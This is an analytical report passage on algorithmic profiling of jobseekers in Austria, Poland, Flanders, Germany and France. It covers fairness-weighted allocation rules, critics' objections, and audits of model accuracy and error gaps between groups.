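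An extra month of work for someone who would otherwise work *µ* months has a weight of *µ*^−ε. With ε at 0.5, an extra month counts twice as much for someone who expects 5 months of work as for someone who expects 20. With ε at 1, it counts four times as much. As ε grows without limit, the rule approaches the philosopher John Rawls's idea that the worst-off come first.

In the example, *µ* can stand for the chance of avoiding long-term unemployment, which training raises from 0.20 to 0.25 for Ana and from 0.50 to 0.70 for Ben. When ε is 1, Ana's gain is log(0.25/0.20) = 0.22 and Ben's is log(0.70/0.50) = 0.34, so Ben gets the place. When ε is 2, Ana's gain is 1.00 and Ben's is 0.57, so Ana gets it. The choice switches at an ε of about 1.4.

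Körtner and Bach applied the formula to 62,475 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how many months each person would be employed after a computer, language or vocational course, after job-search assistance, and with no programme. They then used a computer to reassign everyone, without filling more places on any programme than the service had actually filled. Places could stay empty, which mattered because job-search assistance reduced employment by about a month on average. The table shows the average gain in months of employment compared with giving no one a programme.

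| ε | Quarter with the worst prospects | Second quarter | Third quarter | Quarter with the best prospects | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising ε from 0 to 1 gave people in the worst-off quarter over half a month more employment each and reduced the overall average by only 0.05 months. The average fell so little because the people with the worst prospects gained most from some of the courses. Vocational training, for example, added 6.4 months for the worst-off quarter and nothing for the best-off.

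The formula contains no protected attribute, but it changed how gains were divided between groups. Körtner and Bach compared foreign citizens whose first language was not German, French or Italian with everyone else. Raising ε from 0 to 1 increased the foreign citizens' gain from 1.09 to 1.47 months and reduced everyone else's from 0.84 to 0.64. A service that required similar gains for every group would object to the wider gap, although the foreign citizens had worse prospects to begin with. The gains of women and men changed much less.

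These figures are estimates of what would have happened, since no service has tried the rule. Körtner and Bach used the same predictions to assign people and to calculate the gains. This can overstate the benefit, because selecting for large predicted gains also selects people whose gains the model has overestimated. The comparison between values of ε is probably more reliable than the estimated size of the gains.

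### Equal access to each programme

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* starts from equal chances, applied to groups. It calls a rule "action fair" if the programme it assigns, *D*, is statistically independent of the protected attributes, *S*:

*D* ⊥ *S*

Action fairness requires each group to have the same chance of being assigned to each programme, which applies statistical parity to programmes instead of flags. Suppose women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. Assigning everyone to the programme with the largest gain would send all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses, which would violate action fairness. Value fairness looks at outcomes instead, and would allow unequal assignments if they made outcomes more equal. The researchers concede that action fairness makes no sense for some programmes, such as local-language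 courses for native speakers.

Their method is also meant to produce a rule that caseworkers can read. It bases the assignment on age, past earnings and whether the person has a degree, and treats gender and nationality as protected. It first adjusts each person's values to reflect their rank within their own group. For example, a foreign woman with median earnings among foreign women is treated as having the median earnings of all jobseekers. The method then searches for the short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to the highest predicted employment. Finally, it converts those questions back into actual ages and earnings, which gives each group its own thresholds.

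The resulting rule generally assigns people under 31 to a computer course. It assigns older people to one only if their past earnings exceed their group's threshold, and otherwise to vocational training. Two people with the same age and earnings can therefore get different courses because of their gender or nationality.

The researchers tested several rules on the same Swiss records from 2003. They measured the link between group and programme with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link).

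| Rule | Average months employed, out of 31 | Link between group and programme |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best programme for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Short rule using gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Short rule without them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Short rule adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |

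Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the link but did not remove it, because age, earnings and degrees act as proxies for both. The adjustment reduced it much further without lowering average employment. Some of the link remained because the method adjusts each characteristic separately, and combinations of characteristics can still differ between groups.

The adjustment left about 5% of people worse off and 5% better off, mostly by one or two months of employment. Both groups were older and had earned less than the people whose results did not change. Equal access therefore redistributed courses among people with weak prospects, taking little from those with strong prospects.

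Making the rule fairer reduced its benefit only slightly in the simulation, but the loss may be larger in a real service. The simulated rules gave everyone a programme, while the caseworkers had places for only about a quarter of jobseekers. With unlimited places, sending everybody on a computer course does almost as well as any other rule, so changing who goes where loses little benefit. The caseworkers' assignments were also slightly less linked to gender and nationality than those of the adjusted rule.

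### Effects are harder to estimate than risks

A service needs far more data to estimate a gain than a risk. Suppose it has records of 100 people like Ana who took the course and 100 who did not. Its estimate of her 80% risk without training would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 4 percentage points. Its estimate of her 5-point gain would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to tell whether the course helps her at all. The service would need about 560 people like her in each group for the gain to be twice the standard error. In Körtner and Bach's data, only 858 people of all kinds took vocational training, while 47,598 had no programme.

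Unstable recommendations helped end Canada's early targeting system. New Zealand has since introduced a targeting model, but Körtner and Bonoli found little public information about how it makes predictions.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five randomised trials to test how serious the problem is. The trials covered job training, grants to poor families in India, class sizes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches and a treatment for sore throats after surgery. The class-size trial was the only one in which choosing people by estimated gain, based on the characteristics on record, was clearly better than choosing them by risk. The job-training results leaned the same way but were too uncertain to be conclusive. In the job-training trial, people at higher risk of a low income gained no more from training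 than others, which also counts against a highest-risk rule.

Sharma and Wilder then let their model use information about each person's actual outcome, to imitate a service with much better predictions. Choosing by gain produced more total benefit than the highest-risk rule in all five trials, and usually still did when they biased the data by removing selected cases. Where it did, a policymaker would typically have had to give a high-risk person at least four and a half times the weight of a low-risk person before preferring the highest-risk rule.

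Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of good data, and that services should accept some bias in return for larger datasets. Their second test shows the value of better predictions, but it gave the model information that no service could have. A service with few past participants may still do better to rank people by risk or rely on average effects for broad groups.

### When the largest gains go to others

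A largest-gain rule can leave the people in greatest need with nothing. Körtner and Bach simulated a programme that mostly helped people who already had good prospects. Under the largest-gain rule, the worst-off quarter gained nothing. They gained 0.10 months with ε at 0.5 and 0.76 months with ε at 1, but setting ε to 1 reduced the average gain for everyone by 23%. When the programme mostly helped people with poor prospects, setting ε to 1 reduced the average by only 2%.

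European studies mostly find the more favourable situation, in which disadvantaged jobseekers gain most. In Flanders, Cockx and colleagues found the largest gains among recent migrants who spoke little Dutch. One reason is that people lose less by spending time on a course if they are unlikely to find a job soon, but the migrants' advantage continued after the courses ended. Reassigning participants to the programmes that helped them most, without adding places, could have raised their time in employment by nearly 20%. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021), which studied welfare recipients in Germany, found that people with the worst work histories gained most. Assigning people to programmes according to how much they would gain could have raised the average effect by more than 30% if places had been unlimited.

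In these countries, a largest-gain rule would have given many programme places to people with poor job prospects. The results also count against the Austrian argument that expensive programmes do too little for such people, but they do not refute it. The Flemish study left out people over 55 and people with disabilities, and the Swiss data also exclude people over 55, so both omit many of the people AMAS would have placed in group C.

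Some jobseekers will gain little from any programme on offer, whatever the average gain for their group. Supporters of a need rule would still give Ana the training place, but she would spend weeks on a course that leaves her risk at 75%. Giving her extra weight in the formula can move her up the list, but it doesn't make the course work any better. Körtner and Bach therefore treat inequality as partly a fault of the programmes. If a service estimates that many people are like Ana, it needs to develop something that would help them, such as longer training or a subsidised job.

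## The case against profiling

Some critics of profiling think the main harm comes from the system's purpose and how it treats people, so correcting the model would not remove it. Even if AMAS had made equally few errors for women and men, and for migrants and natives, most people in group C would still have lost general access to courses under the service's plan, including those whose poor prospects the model had predicted correctly.

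The critics include Allhutter and colleagues in Vienna, and digital-rights organisations such as epicenter.works in Austria, Panoptykon in Poland and La Quadrature du Net in France. The Viennese researchers examine how an employment service rations help, while the French group mainly opposes surveillance. La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control* objects that agencies collected people's data to run public services and now use it to police them.

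### How a budget aim became a category of people

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter and colleagues study AMAS using eight documents from December 2017 to August 2019. These include the developers' papers, a report by Austria's Court of Auditors and the employment service's answers to official inquiries. AMAS was still being tested, so the researchers could study what its makers planned and how they justified it, but not how caseworkers used it.

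They first argue that AMAS began as a tool for helping more people with the same budget and became a way to make further cuts. In 2017 the Court of Auditors described it as a project to increase efficiency, at a time when the service had more jobseekers, a stagnating budget and few staff. By February 2019 the social affairs ministry hoped for savings in staff and resources.

To save money in this way, the service had to decide where its spending achieved least. By its tests of success, a course for someone unlikely to find enough work looked like a poor investment. The service used the tests and cut-offs to sort jobseekers into groups A, B and C on this basis. Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of a clear reason for the periods used in the tests, which affect who passes. For example, a woman who finds a steady job after 20 months has worked for only about 120 days by the end of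 the 24-month period, so she fails a test that requires 180.

Critics also argue that the categories made social disadvantage look like a personal trait. Of the predictors in AMAS, only the type of regional labour market describes anything beyond the jobseeker. But the weights on the predictors come from the records of hundreds of thousands of people and largely reflect whom employers hire. A caseworker sees "female" or "health impairment" in the jobseeker's file but sees nothing about the employers who turned such applicants down. Austrian law also allowed the service to collect data on employers' recruitment, but the service did not use this data in AMAS.

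The service replied that its scores captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market, which is a good answer to anyone who says the scores are wrong. Allhutter and colleagues object instead to the service's plan to use the scores, even correct ones, to offer less help to people whom employers already rejected.

For people in group C, the ministry wanted to "stabilize their personal situation and strengthen their motivation". According to Allhutter and colleagues, this wording implies that the long-term unemployed are unstable and unmotivated. They also doubt that such support would have moved many people out of group C, because it could change little in their data except the record of earlier programmes.

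Less help could also make the predictions come true. Suppose people with a certain combination of characteristics have a 24% chance of finding work, and 3 percentage points of that come from courses. They fall just below the 25% cut-off and lose the courses, so only 21% find work. When the developers update the model, similar people score 21%, which puts them further below the cut-off. The Ombudsman Board reasoned that if the predictions of poor prospects had proved correct, the service's support had not improved those people's prospects.

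### Lost help, stigma and unanswered questions

Austria's planned cut in help was not carried out because AMAS never went into national use. The employment service did report that a high proportion of refugees fell into group C, and the government of the time also wanted to cut support for refugees.

Poland introduced a similar system in 2014. Job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using a computer score based on their records and interview answers. The profile determined which programmes a person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, had the narrowest choice.

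Panoptykon campaigned against the system, and in 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis because a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out what personal data job centres could use. Poland ended the profiling in 2019. Campaigners elsewhere cite the ruling as a precedent, but it concerned who may authorise the use of data, so it is not evidence that the scores were inaccurate or unfair.

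Better evidence of harm comes from a 2015 study of the Polish system, which Allhutter and colleagues cite. In it, Niklas and colleagues found that counsellors became more suspicious of jobseekers who asked how the system had reached a decision, so a right to an explanation is of little use to those who fear that asking for one will count against them.

The Austrian employment service planned to have caseworkers tell jobseekers their group, the factors that mattered most and the reasons for any change. But the factors were so coarse that they might not have explained much. A jobseeker with a bad back and one recovering from cancer would both have been told that they had a "health impairment".

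Jobseekers also had little say in how the service described them. Austria's constitutional court recognised a third gender in 2018, but AMAS offered only male and female. Austrian campaigners wanted the service to score people only with their consent, and not to disadvantage anyone who refused.

Stigma is so far mostly a fear. Allhutter and colleagues worry that a group C label could follow someone from the first day of unemployment and reinforce caseworkers' prejudices. The developers' figures suggest that the label would have been rare at the start of unemployment but common after a year.

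In France, charities fear a different mistake, that the system underestimates people's difficulties. An algorithm helps decide which organisation looks after recipients of the minimum income benefit. Secours Catholique (2025), a charity that helped bring a legal challenge against the new penalties, warns that people with several social problems end up on a route meant for those ready to work. They must then complete at least 15 hours of activities a week, and risk a penalty if they cannot.

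### Tracking job search in Flanders

The Flemish employment service, VDAB, has a dashboard that shows its counsellors jobseekers' efforts to find work. VDAB introduced it to make decisions fairer, less biased and more efficient. *Changing the Activation of At-Risk Jobseekers* (Zwaenepoel and Zanoni, 2025) studied its effects through interviews, meetings with managers and internal documents.

They found that the dashboard directed counsellors' attention to particular data points and away from differences such as race and class. It also created a new category of vulnerable people, those with poor digital skills. Counsellors came to judge a person's chances mainly by digital illiteracy, which also determined what support the person got.

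A dashboard that tracks activity on the employment service's website may record almost nothing about a roofer who looks for work by phoning builders and asking former colleagues. It will record much more about an office worker who applies through the website, even if she is no closer to finding a job. A fairness audit that compared men with women, or migrants with natives, could easily overlook the roofer, because poor computer skills are not a legally protected attribute.

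The study documents a change in how counsellors see jobseekers, but it does not establish that people with poor digital skills took longer to find work as a result. Some may have benefited, if a counsellor noticed the problem and offered a computer course.

### Selecting people for checks in France

France Travail, the French employment service, is testing a model that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are looking for work as the rules require. The number of checks rose from 200,000 in 2017 to 944,000 in 2025, and the government wants 1.5 million in 2027, according to Olcina (2026), in *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler*. That target is about a quarter of the number of people now registered.

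La Quadrature du Net and Radio France revealed the test in July 2026 by publishing an internal document. The model uses 26 variables to class each person as "suspect" or "not suspect". Suspects are checked first, but the model does not impose penalties. The variables include education, time on the register, recent interviews and whether the person has missed an appointment. 24matins' *France Travail et l’IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) reports that another is whether the jobseeker has put a CV online. The test covers only people who left their last job by mutual agreement with their employer, but France Travail plans to extend it to other groups and to produce new lists every month.

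France Travail uses an algorithm to choose which unemployed people to check. Its developers trained it on 60,000 earlier checks, according to *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (Jonniaux, 2026). If inspectors were stricter with people who had little schooling in those checks, the model would select more people with little schooling.

Even an accurate model can distribute needless checks unevenly. Suppose 150 of 1,000 jobseekers are breaking the rules, and the service can check 200 people:

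| | Random selection | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers found | 30 | 100 |
| Needless checks | 170 | 100 |
| Chance of a needless check for someone who follows the rules | 20% | 12% |
| The same chance for someone without an online CV | 20% | 35% |
| The same chance for someone with an online CV | 20% | 5% |

In this example, 200 of the 850 people who follow the rules have no CV online, and they receive 70 of the model's 100 needless checks. The model finds more than three times as many rule-breakers as random checks would and checks fewer innocent people overall, but it leaves innocent people without an online CV worse off. Socialist members of the Assemblée nationale made this argument in an earlier amendment, which would have required the service to publish its selection method. They said that random checks treat jobseekers equally, whereas targeting singles some out in advance.

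Developers could reduce the gap with correction methods from fairness research, but La Quadrature du Net would still object because it opposes the growth of the checks themselves. Its *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) presents a second internal document, about a generative AI tool that would summarise the files of people under investigation and highlight points for attention. France Travail expects the time saved to help it carry out about 400,000 more checks in 2027 than in 2026, without more staff.

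At first, the tool will not be able to start a check or contact anyone, and staff will approve any penalty. The document also mentions "continuous" checks and a plan to make checks systematic by 2030. La Quadrature du Net predicts that the tool will eventually choose people, question them by email or text message and pass doubtful cases to staff. The group's reasoning about cost is plausible, because staff time has so far limited the number of checks and automation removes much of that limit. At the French family benefits agency, more than 27 million of 28.7 million checks are already automated.

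The campaigners' strongest evidence of discrimination also comes from the family benefits agency. After obtaining the code of the agency's risk model, La Quadrature du Net concluded that the model leads to far more checks on poor people, disabled people and women raising children alone. Panoptykon has since joined La Quadrature du Net's court case against that model. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the France Travail model, so the fear that it discriminates remains unconfirmed.

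France Travail argues in an internal document that the model removes preconceptions by selecting files on objective criteria. In 2024, the agency's director answered earlier criticism from La Quadrature du Net by saying that algorithms help counsellors make decisions, or relieve them of paperwork so that they can concentrate on supporting jobseekers. Solidaires' trade union leaflet, *IA et algorithme de profilage…. Notre perte se profile !*, quotes this reply. The agency still makes the point about paperwork, as franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026) reports. That point is a reasonable defence of a tool that drafts emails, but a weaker defence of the tool for checks, because France Travail intends to spend the time saved on further checks.

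### Harm to caseworkers and the public

A profiling system meant to save caseworkers time may give them more work. The Austrian service expected caseworkers to explain each score, discuss it with the jobseeker and correct it where necessary. Allhutter and colleagues expected these duties to conflict with the savings the ministry wanted, because they take longer than accepting the score and Austrian caseworkers already have heavy workloads and short appointments. AMAS stopped before anyone could measure this conflict.

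Some evidence comes from a different kind of tool, LegO, which France Travail uses to find job adverts that break the rules. Its analysis is about 82% accurate, and counsellors have to correct its mistakes by hand. JILPT (2025), a Japanese labour research institute, reports complaints that counsellors spend more time supporting the AI than supporting jobseekers.

Solidaires fears that AI will also take the skill out of counsellors' work and eventually replace some of them. It notes that France Travail no longer requires new counsellors to have two years of higher education. The union blames AI for this, but offers no evidence of a connection.

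The public pays if a system wastes money. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation published by the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes helped people with poor prospects less than those in the middle, and concluded that shifting resources as planned would not bring the expected efficiency gains. If so, jobseekers in group C would have lost their courses for no benefit.

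Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to debate such systems before they are used. The Austrian developers' first paper did not cover how caseworkers would use the scores, and they published a second one on the system's social effects only after official inquiries. In France, the employment service once told La Quadrature du Net that it used algorithms only to detect fraud such as identity theft, not to check people's job searches. By 2026 it was testing an algorithm to check job searches, and the public learned of it from a leaked document. France's national audit office had warned in January 2026 that the agency's use of AI carried high risks for personal data, transparency and bias, according to 24matins.

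### Starting from what jobseekers need

Some researchers and campaigners would start with jobseekers' own aims, which can differ from those of the employment service. The service usually wants people off benefits quickly, while a jobseeker may want a job that fits around childcare, uses her training or lasts beyond the summer. A model trained to predict any job of 90 days counts every such job as the same success, whether or not it meets the jobseeker's aims.

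A tool designed around the jobseeker would give her information and leave the choice to her. It might tell a former shop assistant how many people like her found permanent work after a bookkeeping course, and how many did after a care course. She could ignore the answer without losing anything, and her caseworker would not see it unless she agreed. The Austrian campaigners' demands would move the service towards this. They wanted it to ask for jobseekers' consent, separate scores from decisions about funding, publish the model and assess its effects on people before introducing it. They also wanted more counsellors.

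Such a tool could still fail. Bob Emploi, the French online adviser, did not ration support, but it had no effect on re-employment in its trial. Voluntary tools may also mainly help people already comfortable with computers, which would repeat the problem in Flanders. A service with too few places on the bookkeeping course would still have to turn some applicants away.

### Rationing and stigma without algorithms

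Defenders of profiling reply that employment services rationed help and labelled people long before they had models. The German caseworkers' interviews and the Flemish age rule are examples. The Austrian service told the Ombudsman Board that caseworkers judged jobseekers' prospects more negatively than the software did. Critics accept part of this. Allhutter and colleagues cite Gangadharan and Niklas, who note that people dealing with welfare offices already feel powerless and that automation may make this worse.

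The reply is a good argument that abolishing the model would not abolish the harm, but it does not justify giving less help to the people with the worst prospects. A caseworker who is pessimistic about a jobseeker may offer more help, whereas under the Austrian plan a pessimistic score would have led to less. Allhutter and colleagues also suggest that the caseworkers' lower estimates may simply have reflected caution. A cut-off in the software also affects more people than one prejudiced caseworker does, because it applies across the whole country.

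Defenders can also point out that employment services choose how to use the scores. Flanders calls people with high risk scores sooner, so Austria could have kept its model and given group C more help. This seriously weakens the objection to profiling itself, since much of the critics' evidence concerns how particular services used it.

The critics' best response is that a service can change its rules once the scores exist. When people said AMAS discriminated against women, the service cited a policy of equal funding for women and men, which the authorities later discontinued. The French service's assurance about job-search checks did not last either. A promise to use scores only to help people is therefore more reliable if the law makes it hard to break.

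Neither side can yet say much about how the French tools affect jobseekers. The *Rapport intermédiaire* of the Comité scientifique d'évaluation de la loi pour le plein emploi, the official committee evaluating France's employment reform, lists two relevant questions for future research: whether algorithmic tools help people leave unemployment, and how well the new checks and penalties work. Critics who would abolish profiling still have to say how a service should choose among applicants when places are scarce.

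## Does fairness cost accuracy?

An employment service can try to make its model's predictions fairer, but the changes may make them less accurate. Audits of models from Flanders, Germany and Vienna measured parts of this trade-off. In Germany, leaving gender and nationality out of the models barely reduced their accuracy, but large gaps between groups remained. In Vienna, stronger corrections narrowed the gap between women and men but lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. The Viennese test included only about 200 people, so the loss of accuracy in a full-sized system is uncertain.

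### Flanders: false alarms by origin

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, audited a model used by the Flemish employment service. They obtained the January 2018 version's predictions for the 288,765 people who registered as jobseekers during 2016. The model estimates each person's chance of finding a job lasting at least 28 days within six months. Its predictors include earlier unemployment, work experience, education, languages, age, preferred jobs and regions, and activity on the service's website, such as updating a CV. They do not include origin.

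The researchers compared the model with the lottery and the low-education rule that Van Landeghem and colleagues also report. Overall accuracy was 50% for the lottery, 58% for the rule and 66% for the model. Each method flagged 33.8% of jobseekers, which for the model meant everyone with a predicted chance below 45%. Struyven (2020), in *The profiling system of the PES in Flanders using artificial intelligence*, breaks the results down by origin:

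| | Lottery | Education rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Belgian origin | 51.5% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, foreign origin | 45.8% | 51.5% | 66.0% |
| False-alarm rate, Belgian origin | 34.0% | 23.2% | 14.8% |
| False-alarm rate, foreign origin | 34.1% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Ratio of the two false-alarm rates | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.63 |
| Missed-case rate, Belgian origin (calculated) | 66% | 62% | 58% |
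| Missed-case rate, foreign origin (calculated) | 66% | 52% | 31% |

The missed-case rate is the share of people who stayed out of work whom the method did not flag. Struyven does not give it, but it follows from the other figures. A lottery that flags 33.8% of people is right about 33.8% of those who stay out of work and 66.2% of those who find it. If *p* is the share of a group that stays out of work, the lottery's accuracy is 0.338*p* + 0.662(1 − *p*). Its accuracy is 51.5% for people of Belgian origin, so their *p* is about 45%. For people of foreign origin it is 45.8%, so *p* is about 63%. Each method's missed cases are its total errors minus its false alarms.

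Among people who found work, the model had flagged 39% of those of foreign origin and 15% of those of Belgian origin, a ratio of 2.6. Much of this difference comes from the groups' unequal unemployment rates. If precision and recall had been equal in both groups, the ratio would still have been about 2.

People of foreign origin fared better under the model than under the education rule, even though the ratio makes the model look less fair. Their false-alarm rate was 4 percentage points lower and their missed-case rate about 20 points lower. The ratio rose only because false alarms fell even more among people of Belgian origin. Accuracy improved by 14.5 points for people of foreign origin and by 6 points for people of Belgian origin, so the model closed the accuracy gap that existed under the education rule.

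Unlike false alarms, missed cases were more common among people of Belgian origin. The model failed to flag 58% of those who stayed out of work, compared with 31% of their counterparts of foreign origin. This puts people of Belgian origin at a disadvantage where a flag brings earlier help, as in Flanders. If the service used the flags to select people for checks instead, false alarms would matter more, and people of foreign origin would be better off if those to be checked were chosen at random.

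The ratio also depends on the cut-off. With a strict cut-off, the service flags few people, but most of them are of foreign origin, so the ratio is high and accuracy is low. As the service flags more people, the ratio falls. It would reach 1 if the service flagged everybody, but accuracy would then be about 49%, the share of jobseekers who stay out of work. Accuracy peaks at 66%, with a cut-off between these two extremes.

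Desiere and Struyven plotted accuracy against the ratio at different cut-offs so that officials could see what they would give up with each choice. They regard some trade-off between the two as unavoidable in any form of profiling. But they also found that, depending on the cut-off, the model could achieve higher accuracy than the education rule at the same ratio, or a lower ratio at the same accuracy.

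A lower ratio between two groups' error rates does not always mean a smaller burden. Suppose a strict cut-off wrongly flags 1% of people of Belgian origin and 4% of people of foreign origin, and a loose one wrongly flags 50% and 75%. The ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, while the difference grows from 3 percentage points to 25. If a flag leads to a compulsory appointment, the loose cut-off is much worse for people of foreign origin.

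Kern and colleagues note in their account of the audit that the Flemish model also produced more false alarms among older people and people with disabilities. The service updates the model automatically, so these gaps may have changed since.

### Germany: gaps without gender or nationality

German caseworkers profile jobseekers themselves, so Kern and colleagues had to build their own models. They trained the models on samples of 20,000 unemployment spells from each year between 2010 and 2015, and tested them on all 89,710 spells in their data that began in 2016. Of these, 12.8% lasted more than a year. The records provided 157 predictors, most of them about past jobs, unemployment and benefits.

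The researchers compared ordinary logistic regression, penalised logistic regression, a random forest and gradient boosting. Penalised regression shrinks the model's weights to keep it from relying on chance patterns. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Gradient boosting did best, with an area under the curve of 0.77. When it flagged the 10% of spells with the highest risk, 37% of the flags were correct, and it found 29% of the long-term unemployed. When it flagged the top 25%, 30% of the flags were correct, and it found 58% of the long-term unemployed.

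Kern and colleagues fitted every model with and without gender and nationality. For gradient boosting, leaving out both attributes lowered the area under the curve from 0.771 to 0.770. Under the top 25% rule, the model without them identified 57.6% of the 11,508 long-term unemployed people instead of 58.0%, or about 46 fewer people.

Proxy variables probably explain why the loss was so small, and also why the flags still differed between groups. Kern and colleagues' 2021 preprint lists the gaps for models that used neither attribute. The table gives those for gradient boosting, in percentage points:

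| | Women compared with men | Foreigners compared with Germans | The same, among people with a high school diploma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually long-term unemployed | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Flagged, top 10% rule | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| Flagged, top 25% rule | +7 | −12 | −7 |
| Flagged, middle 50% rule | −3 | +23 | +19 |

Foreigners (people without German nationality) were slightly less likely than Germans to become long-term unemployed. Under the top 25% rule, the model widened this difference from 2 points to 12. The gap was smaller among people with a diploma, so education explains part of it. The gaps were even wider for foreign men.

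Under the middle 50% rule, the same scores gave foreigners a large advantage in access to help, because many of them scored in the middle of the range. A German service could therefore reverse the gap between foreigners and Germans without changing its model. Kern and colleagues warn that the rule is not necessarily good for foreigners, since a programme may not help the people who get it, and a wrong prediction can force someone to attend needlessly.

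The Flemish model flagged people of foreign origin too readily, while the German models erred the other way, missing more of the long-term unemployed among foreigners than among Germans under both high-risk rules. This may be partly because the studies defined the outcome differently. The Flemish model predicts whether a person finds work, but a spell of unemployment in the German data can also end because the person stops contacting the service. If foreigners more often leave the register without a job, they count as quick successes only in the German data. The Flemish audit also classified people by origin, while the German audit used citizenship, so it counted a German citizen with Turkish parents as German.

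Kern and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of long-term unemployed people the model flags and the share of other jobseekers it leaves unflagged. For gradient boosting, balanced accuracy rose from 61% to 69% when the model flagged the 25% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk instead of the top 10%. But across the models, balanced accuracy differed more between groups under the looser rule. The flags under the strict rule matched the actual differences between groups most closely, but they missed most of the long-term unemployed.

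The researchers also tried training the models only on the most recent year, in case older records contained more discrimination. The area under the curve for gradient boosting fell from 0.770 to 0.763. Its gap between foreigners and Germans under the top 25% rule narrowed from 12 points to 8, but the gaps of the other models hardly changed. Discarding old records therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but it did not reliably make the models fairer.

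### Similar accuracy, different people

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still flag different people. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) examined this with the same German records in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*. Each model flagged 8,972 spells under the top 10% rule. The researchers measured the overlap between two models' lists with the Jaccard similarity, *J*, which is the number of spells on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Because the lists are the same length, the share of each list that also appears on the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*).

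The lists from penalised logistic regression and gradient boosting shared 72% of their spells (*J* = 0.56). About 2,500 spells on each list were missing from the other, although the two models had similar areas under the curve, 0.76 and 0.77. Even for the two most similar models, the random forest and gradient boosting, roughly 1,900 spells on each list were missing from the other. Under the top 25% rule, the overlap between penalised regression and gradient boosting was greater, at 84%.

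For a jobseeker near the cut-off, an early appointment can therefore depend on which method the developer chose. This weakens the claim that statistical models remove discretion from the allocation of help. Each model gives two people with the same record the same result, but another model of similar quality might have given both a different one.

The choice of model also affected how many foreigners were flagged. These are the results for the top 25% rule, again without gender or nationality as predictors:

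| Model | Area under the curve | Long-term unemployed found | Foreigners among those flagged | Gap between foreigners and Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.700 | 47.9% | 21% | +1 point |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.760 | 56.5% | 15% | −9 points |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 56.6% | 12% | −13 points |
| Gradient boosting | 0.770 | 57.6% | 12% | −12 points |

The figures for gradient boosting imply that it flagged about 15% of foreigners' spells and 27% of Germans'.

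Ordinary logistic regression comes closest to statistical parity, but this is a poor reason to choose it, because it predicted worst. The share of the long-term unemployed it identified was almost 10 percentage points lower than with gradient boosting, and Kern and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped most for particular groups. A service that compared models only by the share of foreigners flagged would still have chosen it.

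Penalised logistic regression is a better candidate. It identified almost exactly the same share of the long-term unemployed as the random forest, with a gap of 9 points instead of 13. A service that chose it over the random forest could narrow the gap without losing recall, and outsiders could read the model's weights. To notice this, the service would have to compare several models by group before choosing one.

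The models should also be checked for unfairness by age, which was the most important predictor in the random forest and in gradient boosting. The two regressions relied more on how long people had worked or received benefits. Under the top 10% rule, ordinary logistic regression flagged the oldest people on average, with a mean age of 47.8 compared with between 45 and 46 for the other models. Under the top 25% rule it flagged the youngest, with a mean age of 40.5 compared with about 44 or 45 for the others. The German audit compared error rates by gender and nationality but not by age, so it doesn't show whether the models overlooked younger jobseekers who needed help.

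### Vienna: testing the corrections

Achterhold and colleagues tested whether corrections work. They used a survey of young people who registered as jobseekers in Vienna between April and September 2014, linked to official employment records. They selected the 678 who were under 25, fitted models and corrections on 70% of them, and tested these on the remaining 30%, about 200 people.

They rebuilt the AMAS model for young adults from its published weights and also fitted a new logistic regression. Both predicted whether a person would meet AMAS's short-term test of success. AMAS could not place anyone under 25 in group C, so each person went into either group A, which got less help, or group B. A missed case is someone placed in group A who did not find enough work, and a false alarm is someone placed in group B who did.

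AMAS classified 67% of the test sample correctly. Its other error figures imply that it placed only about 20 people in group A, and that about half of them did not find enough work. Putting everyone in group B would therefore have been about as accurate, because it would have corrected about ten errors and introduced about ten others. AMAS's documentation reports that 73% of group A placements were correct, compared with 50% in this sample.

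Most of the errors affected young women. AMAS assigned about 21% of the women to group A, compared with about 2% of the men. Among people who did not find enough work, the share wrongly assigned to group A was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. If women made up about 40% of the test sample, as they did in the data overall, nearly all of the ten missed cases were women.

Critics had objected that AMAS lowered women's scores, and in the published example from the main model, being female does subtract 0.14, but in the version for young adults it adds 0.20. A young man whose weights add up to 0.50 has a predicted chance of 62% and goes into group B. An otherwise identical woman has a sum of 0.70 and a chance of 67%, just enough for group A. If she has a child, the model subtracts 1.05, and her chance falls to 41%. So AMAS could deprive young women without children of help by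 overestimating their chances, a risk that can't be inferred from the main model's weight.

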